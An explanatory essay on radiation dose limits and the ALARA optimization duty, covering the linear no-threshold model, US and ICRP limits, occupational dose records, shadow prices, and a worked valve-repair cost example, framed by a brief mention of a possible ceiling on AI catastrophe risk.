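# Why radiation dose limits rarely bind, and what that suggests for a ceiling on AI risk

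## The radiation rules and what it means for a limit to bind

Radiation protection is the science, law and workplace practice of shielding people from ionizing radiation, which carries enough energy to damage DNA. Its rules cover nuclear power stations, hospitals, research laboratories and industrial radiography crews, and in most countries they have two parts. The first is a dose limit, the most radiation that one person may lawfully receive from regulated sources. The second is a duty on operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the limit, taking economic and societal factors into account. American regulators abbreviate this duty to ALARA, while international bodies usually call it optimization.

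Most measured doses are far below the limits, and the usual explanation is that the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) governs practice. The United States may soon test that explanation. On July 15, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors and radioactive materials, published a proposal to remove ALARA from its regulations and leave the dose limits unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). Lawmakers have a similar choice with artificial intelligence. They could cap the probability of a catastrophe, require developers to keep reducing it, or do both, and how much a cap contributes depends on whether it binds.

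### Units of dose

Physicists measure the energy that radiation leaves in tissue in grays, where one gray is one joule per kilogram. This absorbed dose alone is a poor guide to harm, because some kinds of radiation do more damage per joule than others and some organs develop cancer more readily. Effective dose, measured in sieverts, corrects for both. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP, 2007) defines it as the absorbed dose in each organ, multiplied by a weight for the type of radiation and a weight for the organ's sensitivity, then added up across organs. Doses at work are small, so people measure them in millisieverts (mSv), or in the United States in rem, where 1 rem is 10 mSv.

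The average American receives about 6.2 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation a year, roughly half from natural sources and half from medical imaging, according to figures converted from Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025). A chest X-ray gives 0.02 mSv and a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis about 7.7 mSv. Living within a few miles of a nuclear plant adds 0.001 mSv a year.

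Effective dose describes a standard reference person, averaged over the sexes, rather than the individual worker wearing the badge. In *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection*, Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021) accept it only as an approximate indicator of possible risk, because lifetime cancer risk varies with age, sex and population.

Collective dose is the sum of individual doses in a group. Ten workers who receive 2 mSv each have a collective dose of 0.02 person-sieverts, or 2 person-rem, and so does one worker who receives 20 mSv. A manager deciding whether to spread a job over a larger crew needs to know both the collective dose and the highest individual dose. Harrison and colleagues recommend collective dose for such comparisons. They advise against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations to estimate the number of cancers, because the uncertainties make the result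 more misleading than informative.

### No known safe dose

Large doses of radiation injure tissue directly, but these injuries do not occur below a certain dose, so a regulator can prevent them by setting a limit safely under that threshold. A higher dose also makes cancer more probable, though not more severe, and nobody has established a dose at which the added probability reaches zero.

Regulators therefore use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), in which added risk is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses. ICRP puts the slope at around 5% per sievert for cancer and heritable disease combined, weighted by severity. At that rate, 50 mSv carries an added risk of about 1 in 400, 20 mSv about 1 in 1,000, and 1 mSv about 1 in 20,000. A worker who received 20 mSv every year for forty years would accumulate 800 mSv and an added risk of about 4%.

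The slope is estimated mainly from data on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, many of whom received high doses in an instant. At low doses the effect is hard to see. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point in their lives, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), and an extra tenth of a percentage point is too small to distinguish from that background.

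Nuclear workers offer more direct evidence, because they receive small doses over many years. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, followed 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States. The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray of cumulative dose, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. For the penetrating radiation in the study, a gray is roughly a sievert, so 20 mSv would raise the rate by about 1%. For cumulative doses under 100 milligrays, the estimated increase per gray was about twice as large, with a wider confidence interval.

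Not every study supports LNT. *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* cites a 2018 tally of the main low-dose studies in which 17% gave LNT strong support, 21% moderate support and 31% weak to moderate support, while 14% were inconclusive and 17% gave none. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, whose report Reason summarizes, concluded that studies generally show no statistically significant harm below 100 mSv at low dose rates. But a study too small to detect the risk that LNT predicts will usually find no significant effect whether or not the risk exists, so such results do little to distinguish LNT from a threshold model.

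Doubt about LNT also reduces the estimated risk less than one might think. ICRP's *Low-dose Extrapolation of Radiation-related Cancer Risk* (2005) describes an uncertainty analysis that allowed for the possibility of a universal threshold. Including that possibility only lowered the estimated risk per unit of dose, unless the analysts treated the threshold as virtually certain. Someone who sees a 50% chance that 20 mSv lies below a threshold should halve the expected risk at that dose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, which is still worth some money to avoid.

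A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to reconsider its reliance on LNT and to consider fixed limits instead. In its proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer. It also cited a 2020 analysis that concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv), a fifth of the American annual limit for workers.

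Some risk remains below any limit that a regulator could realistically choose. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, a lead blanket that cuts a worker's dose from 19 mSv to 9 mSv prevents as much expected harm as one that cuts it from 29 mSv to 19 mSv, even though only the second brings the dose under the 20 mSv limit. If the blanket is worth its price above the limit, it is worth the same price below it, so an operator who stops at the limit will leave some cheap reductions undone. Optimization calls for deciding how far to go based on what each further reduction costs.

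### The three principles and the limits

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent charity that the International Congress of Radiology created in 1928. It has no legal power, but virtually all national radiation rules follow its recommendations. Its system rests on three principles:

- **Justification.** Any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm. ICRPaedia, an online guide to the ICRP's system, reproduces the commission's gloss that the net benefit need only be positive; finding the best of all alternatives is a job for others.
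- **Optimization.** The likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their individual doses should all be as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and societal factors into account.
- **Limitation.** One person's total dose from regulated sources in planned situations should not exceed the limits. Medical exposure of patients does not count towards the total.

ICRP distinguishes planned situations (such as running a reactor), emergencies, and existing situations (such as radon seeping into houses). The principles of justification and optimization apply in all three, but dose limits apply only in planned situations. Volunteers on a life-saving rescue may exceed the normal limits. Patients have no limit, because a cap could spoil a diagnosis or weaken a treatment. The CT scan mentioned above, for example, delivers more than seven times the annual limit for a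 member of the public. Since natural sources and medical imaging make up nearly all of the average American's 6.2 mSv a year, the limits cover only a small part of the population's exposure.

In planned situations, a dose limit applies to each person, while optimization applies to each source of radiation. American employers must therefore subtract any dose a worker has already received that year in another job from the worker's annual limit. This rule appears in eCFR's *Occupational Dose Limits*, part of a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the federal regulations. The table compares the American figures with those in ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*.

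| Who or what the limit protects | ICRP recommendation | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, effective dose | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, at most 50 mSv in any one year | 50 mSv (5 rem) a year |
| Members of the public, effective dose | 1 mSv a year | 1 mSv (0.1 rem) a year |
| Workers, lens of the eye | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, at most 50 mSv in any one year | 150 mSv a year |
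| Embryo or fetus of a worker who has declared a pregnancy | About 1 mSv over the rest of the pregnancy | 5 mSv over the whole pregnancy |

Over five years, a worker could therefore receive 100 mSv under the ICRP's figures and 250 mSv under the American ones. The gap dates from the early 1990s, when the ICRP lowered its recommendation for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20. The NRC was rewriting its own rules at the time and decided, based on its regulatory experience, not to adopt the lower figure. In 2012 its staff proposed preparatory work for a lower limit, and the commissioners refused.

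### When a limit binds

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has compared ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55 mph speed limit that they must also go "as slow as reasonably achievable", Texas Public Radio reported. He complained that nobody would know how slow that is. If most cars on such a road went 40 mph, an observer couldn't tell from their speeds alone whether the drivers were obeying the second rule, keeping a margin under the speed limit, or slowing down for a bend.

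Economists have a definition that helps here. Picture an operator who must choose one way of doing a job, x, from those available. Each option has a total cost C(x), made up of the money spent on protection plus a money value for the dose that remains, and each gives every person i some dose dᵢ(x). The operator's problem is then to

minimize C(x), subject to dᵢ(x) ≤ L for every person i,

where L is the dose limit. The limit binds if relaxing L would change the option the operator chooses. Its shadow price is the amount by which the lowest achievable total cost falls for each millisievert added to L. A limit that binds has a shadow price above zero; if the shadow price is zero, the operator would do the same thing with a looser limit.

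Suppose, using invented numbers, that holding one worker's annual dose to d mSv costs $50,000 divided by d, and that the employer counts each millisievert as a loss of $500. The total, 50,000/d + 500d, is smallest at 10 mSv, so limits of 20 mSv and 50 mSv both have a shadow price of zero.

If the employer instead counts each millisievert as a cost of only $50, the cheapest dose rises to about 32 mSv, and the 20 mSv limit binds. The worker receives exactly 20 mSv, and the shadow price is 50,000/20² − 50, or $75 per millisievert. The American limit of 50 mSv would still not bind. If the employer assigns no cost to dose, both limits bind, because the cheapest plan is to let the dose rise to the legal limit.

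Whether a dose limit binds depends on the number in the regulation and on everything else that pushes doses down. A limit that doesn't bind while a strong duty keeps doses below it can start to bind once that duty is removed.

### Three claims about low doses

People discussing the dose record often conflate three claims: that few people reach the limit, that the limit has no effect, and that optimization is what keeps doses low. Only the first describes the record, while the other two are about what would happen under different rules.

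A limit can affect doses even when few people reach it. In the smooth example above, L doesn't matter for a worker whose dose is below it, though it still binds for anyone at it. But real choices also come in discrete steps, and then a limit can matter even for a worker whose dose is far below it. For example, a shielding wall might cost $100,000 and cut one worker's annual dose from 70 mSv to 4. At $500 per millisievert, the 66 mSv saved are worth $33,000, so an employer who only compared costs would not build the wall. A limit of 50 mSv forces the employer to build it anyway. The records then show a dose of 4 mSv, less than a tenth of the limit, only because of the limit. Raising L to 51 mSv would change nothing, but raising it to 70 would save the employer a net $67,000 and give the worker 66 mSv more. For choices like this, one has to calculate the shadow price over a relaxation large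 enough to allow the next option.

Uncertainty can also make it hard to see that a limit binds. An employer who cannot predict doses exactly, and who faces penalties for exceeding 50 mSv, might plan for 30 mSv. Most workers would then finish the year well below the limit, even though it had determined the plan.

The claim that optimization keeps doses low needs its own evidence, because doses can be low for other reasons. The source may be weak, as it might be for an assistant in a dental surgery. A plant may have repaired a leaking valve to resume production sooner, which also cut the hours its crew spent near the pipework. Wages, lawsuits and insurance can all make an employer careful without any legal duty to optimize. The limit itself also causes some low doses, like the one behind the shielding wall.

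The American dispute is about whether doses would stay low without the ALARA duty. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Texas Public Radio that removing ALARA would remove companies' incentive to keep up their protective practices. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, asked the NRC whether doses could creep towards the limits, and the agency pointed to its remaining standards and to industry practices. Lyman and the NRC can agree on every recorded dose and still disagree about this. Settling it would require comparing similar workplaces with and without the duty, or following the same workplaces through a change in the duty while the sources, equipment and limit stayed the same.

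## How far below the limits measured doses lie

Dose records can test the first of the three claims, that few people reach the limit. The main records cover different groups of workers and use different counting methods, so their averages range from 0.2% to 10% of the American limit of 50 mSv. Most are below 4%, and neither of the two federal registers in the United States shows anyone above the limit in 2024.

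### Workers worldwide

The broadest survey comes from the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which collects exposure data from governments and published studies. The committee estimated that about 24 million people a year were exposed to radiation at work in 2010–2014 (UN Information Service, 2022). Its estimate of their average dose was about 1.2 mSv a year, down from 1.8 mSv in the late 1990s. The 1.2 mSv average is 6% of the ICRP's limit of 20 mSv a year and about 2% of the American limit.

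Slightly more than half of these workers, 12.6 million, were exposed to natural sources, mainly through mining. Miners breathe radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, and aircrew receive cosmic radiation at altitude. The other 11.4 million were exposed to human-made sources, mainly through medical work but also in places such as nuclear plants and industrial radiography firms.

Doses to workers exposed to natural sources can be compared only loosely with the 20 mSv limit. Most countries paid little attention to natural radiation at work until the 1990s, according to UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of occupational exposure to ionizing radiation* (2022), and some people whose doses are measured are outside regulatory control. ICRP's limits apply only in planned situations, so an office worker in a building with high radon may have no dose limit. The 1.2 mSv average describes routine work, because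 the evaluation leaves out doses from accidents such as Chornobyl and Fukushima, which UNSCEAR assessed separately.

### Workers in the United States

American records are much more detailed. The NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*, published in March 2026, draws on reports from 166 licence holders. They run power reactors, make nuclear fuel, store spent fuel, manufacture and distribute radioactive materials, or carry out industrial radiography. They monitored 90,579 people in 2024, of whom 42,352 had a measurable dose, meaning any reported dose above zero. People with a measurable dose averaged 1.6 mSv, or 3.2% of the limit.

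Most individual doses were lower than that average. About 82% of the people monitored received less than 1 mSv, the annual limit for a member of the public. Around 900 people, or 1%, received 10 mSv or more, and 130 received 20 mSv or more. Five of those 130 received between 40 and 50 mSv, and nobody received more than 50. Even the 130 did not necessarily exceed ICRP's recommended limit, which is 20 mSv a year averaged over five years.

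Power reactors employed most of these people. Of the 81,608 people monitored at reactors, 35,720 had a measurable dose, and they averaged 1.4 mSv. Seventeen reactor workers received 20 mSv or more, and none reached 30. Industrial radiographers, who use gamma rays to look for flaws in welds and metal parts, had the highest average, at 5.0 mSv among those with a measurable dose. They also made up most of the people who received 20 mSv or more.

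One year's figures for one plant can mislead, because reactor crews receive much of their dose during outages, when they open the reactor vessel to refuel it and do maintenance that they cannot do while it runs. Shearon Harris, a one-reactor plant in North Carolina, had a collective dose of 0.3 person-rem in 2023, when it had no outage, and 19.7 person-rem in 2024, when it had a 33-day refuelling outage. The national total is steadier because different plants refuel in different years.

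The Department of Energy (DOE) keeps a separate register for its nuclear weapons sites, laboratories and clean-up projects, which follow the department's own rules but have the same 50 mSv limit. *Occupational Radiation Exposure Report for CY 2024* (Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2026) covers 84,969 monitored people, including some visitors. Of these, 16,308, or 19%, had a measurable dose, and their average was 0.57 mSv, or 1.1% of the limit. About 97% of everyone monitored received less than 1 mSv. Twelve people received between 10 and 20 mSv, and nobody received more.

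Only one person in the DOE register went above 20 mSv between 2020 and 2024. In 2020 a protective glove inside a sealed work cabinet at Los Alamos National Laboratory was breached, radioactive material escaped into the air, and a worker took some into the body. The recorded dose was 30 mSv. When someone inhales or swallows radioactive material, the department adds up the dose it will deliver over the next 50 years and assigns all of it to the year of intake.

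### Reactors in other countries

The main record of doses at reactors worldwide is the Information System on Occupational Exposure (ISOE), a database that the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency run jointly. It covers over 91% of the world's operating commercial power reactors. The average collective dose in 2022 was 0.49 person-sieverts per reactor, according to NEA's *Occupational Exposures at Nuclear Power Plants* (2025). ISOE (2025) has since released 2024 reports from 12 of the 31 participating countries.

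Comparing a collective dose with a limit for one person requires knowing how many people shared the dose. In 2024, an average of 560 people per American reactor received a measurable dose. If the same number shared the worldwide average collective dose per reactor, each would have received about 0.9 mSv at that reactor. This is only a rough guess, since crews differ in size and many contractors also work at other plants during the year.

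Doses also vary by reactor type. Pressurized water reactors averaged 0.41 person-sieverts in 2022, while boiling water reactors averaged 0.65. In a boiling water reactor, steam from the core drives the turbine directly and carries radioactivity into that part of the plant, while a pressurized water reactor keeps its radioactive water in a separate circuit. Pressurized heavy water reactors, most of them in Canada, averaged 1.29, largely because of refurbishment and other maintenance work.

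### People living near nuclear plants

Members of the public don't wear badges, so analysts estimate their doses from what a plant releases, how it spreads through air and water, and how much of it reaches people living nearby. Living within a few miles of an American nuclear plant adds an estimated 0.001 mSv a year, which is 0.1% of the 1 mSv public limit. Someone who eats a lot of fish caught near a discharge pipe could receive more than a neighbour who doesn't.

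The next table compares the averages for American workers and residents with the American limits, and the worldwide estimate with ICRP's 20 mSv.

| Group | Annual limit | Average for everyone covered, as a share of the limit | Average for those with a measurable dose, as a share of the limit | People at or above 20 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers worldwide, 2010–2014 (UNSCEAR) | 20 mSv | 6% | – | – |
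| All workers in the NRC's report, 2024 | 50 mSv | 1.5% | 3.2% | 130 |
| Power reactor workers, 2024 (NRC) | 50 mSv | 1.2% | 2.7% | 17 |
| Industrial radiographers, 2024 (NRC) | 50 mSv | 9% | 10% | 102 |
| Department of Energy sites, 2024 | 50 mSv | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0 |
| Residents near an American nuclear plant | 1 mSv | 0.1% | – | – |

### How the denominator changes the average

An average dose is a collective dose divided by the number of people, which can be counted in several defensible ways. The collective dose in the NRC's 2024 report is 6,816 person-rem. Licence holders submitted 133,240 dose records, which gives an average of 0.5 mSv per record. But 22,509 people had records from more than one licence holder, mostly because they worked at several reactors. Someone who worked at five plants appears in those records as five people with small doses. After the NRC combined each person's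 records, the average rose to 0.75 mSv.

Leaving out people with no measurable dose raises the average again, to 1.1 mSv for the uncombined records and 1.6 mSv for individual people. The highest of these four averages is about three times the lowest, although all four describe the same radiation.

The limit applies to one person's total dose, so checking compliance requires combining their records, which also moves people into higher dose bands. Among those who worked for more than one licence holder, the uncombined records showed five doses between 20 and 30 mSv, while the combined records showed 16 people in that range.

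Choosing whether to average over everyone monitored or only those with a measurable dose is harder, because either average can change even when nobody's exposure does. If an employer gives badges to more office staff, the average for everyone monitored falls. If it buys more sensitive badges, people whose doses were previously too small to detect join the measurable group, and that group's average falls.

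The two averages can move in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2024, the average measurable dose at DOE sites rose by 12%, from 0.51 to 0.57 mSv, because the number of people with a measurable dose fell by 12% while the collective dose fell by only 2%. The average across everyone monitored fell by about 5%, because the collective dose fell and the number of people monitored grew.

The average dose is lower still when it includes all DOE workers. DOE had the equivalent of about 162,600 full-time workers in 2024, and the collective dose averaged 0.057 mSv for each of them, a tenth of the average for those with a measurable dose. The share of people with a measurable dose is higher over a longer period. In a typical recent year, about a fifth to a quarter of the people monitored had one, but ORISE's *10 Year Summary of DOE Occupational Exposure Data* found that 30% of the people monitored between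 2015 and 2024 had one at some point.

Averages per reactor have a similar problem. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors for safety reviews, but official statistics still counted many of them as operational. Idle reactors need little of the work that exposes people. In 2022 Japan had 17 of the 58 boiling water reactors in the ISOE database, and they averaged 0.05 person-sieverts each. Without them, the worldwide average would be about 0.9 person-sieverts instead of 0.65.

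Counting the people in the highest dose bands is a better way to see how close people come to a limit than taking an average. Giving badges to more office workers lowers the average but does not change how many people received 20 mSv. An average is more useful for estimating total harm, if one also knows how many people it covers.

### What the records leave out

American employers do not have to monitor everyone who works near radiation. The NRC requires monitoring for adults who are likely to receive more than 10% of a limit from sources outside the body, and for anyone who enters an area of high radiation. Many employers monitor more people than the rule requires. The workers missing from the records are mostly those expected to receive little dose, so including them would probably lower the average.

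Gaps in reporting are more worrying, because they can hide high doses. The NRC requires annual dose reports from only seven categories of licence holder. Hospitals are not among them, even though medicine is the main source of workers' exposure to human-made radiation worldwide. Many states have taken over the licensing of radioactive materials from the NRC. These Agreement States regulate more than eight times as many radiography, manufacturing and waste disposal facilities as the NRC, and they need not require their licence holders to report doses to the NRC.

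As a result, the American record is nearly complete for power reactors, where doses are low, and much less complete for radiography, where they are highest. The 102 radiographers at or above 20 mSv worked for just 51 licence holders. If state-licensed firms have similar doses, several hundred more American radiographers may reach that level each year. The NRC's combined totals also omit any dose a person received at a DOE site or a state-licensed facility, so someone could in principle exceed 50 mSv without appearing above the limit in any register.

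Measurement error adds further uncertainty. Employers do not have to tell the NRC how precise their dose measurements are, so its statistics treat each reported dose as exact. If a worker leaves a badge in a locker, its reading will be too low, and the error could not be detected from a national total.

The worldwide figures are less reliable. UNSCEAR had hoped for more responses to its survey, and it acknowledges that many exposed workers are not individually monitored. Countries also differ in which workers they monitor and which doses they record. Some record calculated doses even when these fall below the level their equipment can reliably detect, while others record only doses above a set value. UNSCEAR counts a worker as "measurably exposed" if the dose reaches the recording level in use, whereas the NRC counts any dose above zero. Two countries with identical exposures could therefore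 report different numbers of exposed workers and different average doses.

Missing data would have to be extreme to overturn the finding that average doses are low. If UNSCEAR's estimate missed 12 million workers who received 5 mSv a year each, the worldwide average would double to about 2.5 mSv, still only an eighth of ICRP's 20 mSv annual limit. A single missing record, however, could overturn the finding that nobody exceeded the limit.

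### ICRP's expectation of one-tenth

When ICRP set an annual limit of 50 mSv for workers in its 1977 recommendations, it expected average doses to be about a tenth of that, or 5 mSv. At ICRP's present risk estimate, a year at 5 mSv carries an added risk of about 1 in 4,000, against 1 in 400 for a year at the limit. The low expected average mattered for whether the limit was acceptable, because a limit that would be hard to defend as a typical dose is easier to defend if very few people come near it.

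Most American workers now receive much lower doses than the 5 mSv average ICRP expected in 1977. The average measurable dose in the NRC's report is about a third of that, and the average at DOE sites is about a ninth. Only industrial radiographers, at 5.0 mSv, match it. But the American percentages look so low partly because the American limit is high. ICRP's current limit is 20 mSv, and the NRC's average of 1.6 mSv and UNSCEAR's worldwide average of 1.2 mSv are not far below a tenth of that.

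An average of one-tenth of the limit also leaves less room than it seems to, because doses are so unevenly spread. If every dose in the NRC's 2024 report tripled, the average measurable dose would be about 4.8 mSv, still slightly under a tenth of the American limit. But the 130 people who received 20 mSv or more would each have at least 60 mSv, putting them all over the limit. When a few workers receive many times the average dose, keeping everyone under the limit requires an average far below it, so a low average does not by itself show that employers went further than the limit required.

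## How optimization sets a dose below the limit

An employer whose workers are already under the limit needs some way to decide how much further to go. The most explicit method is to put a price on dose and compare it with the price of protection. The employer lists the available options and chooses the one that minimizes

X + aS,

where X is the cost of protection, S is the collective dose that remains, and a is the value of a person-rem, the sum of money treated as worth spending to avoid one person-rem. This is the same total cost as in the definition of a binding limit, with the money value of the dose written out as aS.

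### A valve repair with four options

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten workers must repair a valve on a pipe that carries reactor water. The job takes 400 person-hours at a dose rate of 0.5 mSv an hour, for a total of 200 person-mSv, or 20 person-rem. The employer can accept that dose (option A) or pay to lower it. Option B is lead shielding, which would cut the dose rate to 0.2 mSv an hour. Option C adds practice on a full-size model, which would halve the hours at the valve. Option D also adds a remotely operated tool, which would leave only 50 person-hours there. The table uses a value of $5,200 per person-rem.

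| Option | Cost of protection, X | Collective dose, S (person-rem) | Value of the dose, aS | Total, X + aS | Dose per worker, if shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no extra protection | $0 | 20 | $104,000 | $104,000 | 20 mSv |
| B: shielding | $30,000 | 8 | $41,600 | $71,600 | 8 mSv |
| C: shielding and rehearsal | $60,000 | 4 | $20,800 | $80,800 | 4 mSv |
| D: shielding, rehearsal and remote tool | $150,000 | 1 | $5,200 | $155,200 | 1 mSv |

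Option B has the lowest total. The American limit of 50 mSv doesn't affect the choice, because option A gives each worker 20 mSv and would be legal as long as nobody received more than 30 mSv from other work that year. The employer buys the shielding only because it counts dose as a cost, and option A would have the lowest total if a were zero.

The employer can reach the same answer one step at a time. Shielding avoids 12 person-rem for $30,000, or $2,500 per person-rem. Rehearsal avoids another 4 for $30,000, or $7,500 each, and the remote tool avoids the next 3 for $90,000, or $30,000 each. The employer should keep buying protection until the next step's cost per person-rem exceeds a. Option B is therefore best when a is between $2,500 and $7,500, and option C when it is between $7,500 and $30,000. If a is $20,000, option C costs $140,000 in total, against $190,000 for B and $170,000 for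 D.

### How the NRC values a person-rem

The NRC calculates *a* by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk of a fatal cancer per person-rem. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $900 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer such figures mostly from the extra wages employers have to pay for dangerous work.

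The NRC explains its calculation in *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (NUREG-1530, 2022). It valued a statistical life at $9.0 million, the average of the figures that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Transportation used, and took the EPA's risk estimate of 5.8 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem. Multiplying that value by the risk gives about $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars.

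The agency updates the figure every year for inflation and income growth. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* page now lists $7,300 in 2025 dollars, with a low value of $4,300 and a high value of $10,700 for testing how much a conclusion depends on the figure. At $7,300, option B costs $88,400 and option C costs $89,200, so B is still cheaper, but only by $800. At $10,700, C is cheaper by almost $13,000.

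Earlier values for a person-rem were much lower. The NRC adopted $1,000 as an interim measure in 1975, after a hearing that found published estimates from $10 to $980, and raised it to $2,000 in 1995. At either value, the cheapest choice for the valve repair would have been to do nothing. The $1,000 figure is still in the rule on the design of reactors' radioactive waste systems, the only NRC regulation that contains such a value.

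No regulation sets the value of a for workers' doses. The regulations define ALARA as making every reasonable effort to keep doses as far below the limits as is practical, considering the state of technology and the cost of improvements relative to their benefits. An employer can use X + aS to show that it has met this definition, but the definition does not require the formula. A price on dose may remain even if the ALARA duty is removed. The NRC's 2026 proposal to remove ALARA offers $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a threshold for reasonable cost, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. That figure is in 2014 dollars and is almost 30% below the current one.

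Many reactor operators choose a higher value of a than the NRC does. The NRC accepts this and attributes it to labour costs, especially for workers with rare skills. If a specialist welder receives a large dose on one job, the plant may have to find another for the next. This cost presumably arises because limits and company rules restrict how much dose one person can receive. If so, a dose limit can raise the operator's value of a, and so lower doses, even at a plant where nobody comes near the limit.

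### What the formula leaves out

Because S is a sum, the formula gives the same result however the crew shares the dose. Under option B, ten workers could receive 8 mSv each, or two workers could do all the work and receive 40 mSv each. Both arrangements would be legal in the United States, and under LNT both would cause the same expected number of cancers. But most people would think it less fair to put the whole dose on two workers. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that the employer saves money by leaving out the shielding while the crew bears the risk.

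An employer can build some fairness into the calculation by putting a higher price on high individual doses. Suppose it doubles the price of the part of each worker's dose above 5 mSv. At a base price of $5,200 per person-rem, option B then costs $87,200, because the last 3 mSv of each worker's dose count twice. Option C still costs $80,800 and becomes the best choice. The size of the surcharge is an ethical question that can't be settled with wage data.

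The formula also produces a single total from uncertain inputs. The EPA's 90% confidence interval for the risk runs from 2.8 to 10 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. At the current value of a statistical life, $12.6 million, that puts a between about $3,500 and $12,600, and either B or C could be the best option within that range. An employer who halved a to $3,650, to allow for a 50% chance that such doses are harmless, would still buy the shielding.

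When the costs and benefits of a proposed regulation are close, for instance within a factor of five, NRC staff typically rely more on other considerations. By that standard, every step in the valve example is a close call at $7,300 per person-rem, including the remote tool at $30,000.

The NRC's dollar figure covers deaths from cancer but not cancers that people survive, although the agency has been developing a method to include them. It also leaves out workers' anxiety and public objections to a discharge. When the Commission chose its first figure in 1975, it acknowledged that the decision involved moral and human values that are hard to quantify.

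### From calculation to structured judgement

In 1950 ICRP recommended reducing exposures to "the lowest possible level", and in 1959 it changed this to "as low as practicable". Neither phrase gave employers a way to work out when to stop reducing doses. In 1973 ICRP proposed an economic rule, under which a dose is as low as reasonably achievable when the gain from reducing it further equals the cost of doing so. The step-by-step comparison for the valve repair applies this rule. A 1983 publication set out the mathematics and showed how to use it in designing and running installations.

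People who tried to apply the method soon found that their decisions depended on more than cost and collective dose. ICRP responded in 1988 with techniques for scoring and ranking options on several factors. In its 1990 recommendations, it acknowledged that optimization could leave some people much worse off than others, and it introduced dose constraints, which exclude options that would give any one person too much from a single source.

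ICRP's *The Optimisation of Radiological Protection* (2005), a consultation draft that recounts this history, describes optimization as a matter of judgement supported by calculation. Its advice is that numerical methods should inform a decision but never be the only input. A planner following the draft would work through these steps:

1. Establish who receives the dose, and when, where and how.
2. List the feasible ways to reduce it.
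3. Compare them on the factors that matter in the case, such as the highest individual dose, the age and health of the people exposed, the chance of an accident, fairness and cost.
4. Consult the people affected, choose an option and record the reasons.
5. Measure the results, and start again if they differ from what the planner expected.

The effort should be in proportion to the problem, and for most jobs ICRP thinks sound methods and professional skill are enough.

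For the valve repair, this process could easily lead to a different choice. At the current $7,300 per person-rem, option C costs $800 more than option B but halves every worker's dose. A planner could reasonably choose C, especially if rehearsal also makes mistakes less likely.

The drawback is that two competent planners could defend different choices based on the same facts. Once everyone agrees on a, the formula at least gives a definite stopping point. ICRP's draft instead calls optimization a frame of mind, one of always asking whether one has done the best possible in the circumstances, and critics object that this questioning never has to end. The draft also advises regulators to examine an operator's procedures and reasoning rather than the outcome, so they would not normally decide between B and C themselves.

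### One repair from estimate to review

Nuclear plants apply these principles through a routine for planning work. A guide from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) describes it as a loop of planning, preparation, implementation and assessment, in which the lessons from one job inform the plan for the next. Suppose the plant in the example has chosen option C for its valve.

Before the outage, radiation protection staff measure dose rates around the valve or look them up in earlier surveys. Maintenance planners estimate how many people the job needs and for how long. Multiplying the dose rate by the person-hours gives an estimate of 20 person-rem without extra protection. With shielding and rehearsal, the estimate falls to 4 person-rem (200 person-hours at 0.2 mSv an hour).

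**Choice of measures.** The guide recommends that a team from several departments plan the work, because the cheapest way to reduce dose may be outside the radiation protection department's control. Operators might be able to keep nearby pipes full of water, which absorbs radiation, or schedule the repair after another crew has cleaned the system. The team must also count the dose workers receive while putting up the shielding. If that comes to 1 person-rem, the collective dose is 5 person-rem rather than 4.

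A radiation work permit sets out the expected dose rates, the protective clothing, the dose at which each worker's alarm will sound and the conditions for stopping work. Quad Cities, a nuclear plant in Illinois, also introduced "trip tickets", which require workers to determine and account for their dose on each entry. This makes it harder to go in without the right tool and have to go back for it.

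**Live tracking.** Workers wear electronic dosimeters that display their dose as it builds up, and some plants transmit the readings to a supervisor outside the radiation area. Suppose the crew has received 2.6 person-rem after 100 person-hours, when the plan allowed for 2.0. The supervisor stops the job and finds that someone moved a lead blanket to reach a bolt. The crew puts the blanket back and finishes in another 110 person-hours, for a total of 4.8 person-rem.

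**Review.** Afterwards the team compares the 4.8 person-rem with the estimate of 4. The moved blanket accounts for 0.6 of the excess and the ten extra hours for 0.2. Next time, the planners can order a blanket with an opening for the bolt and allow 210 hours. They can also share these lessons with other plants through the ISOE network.

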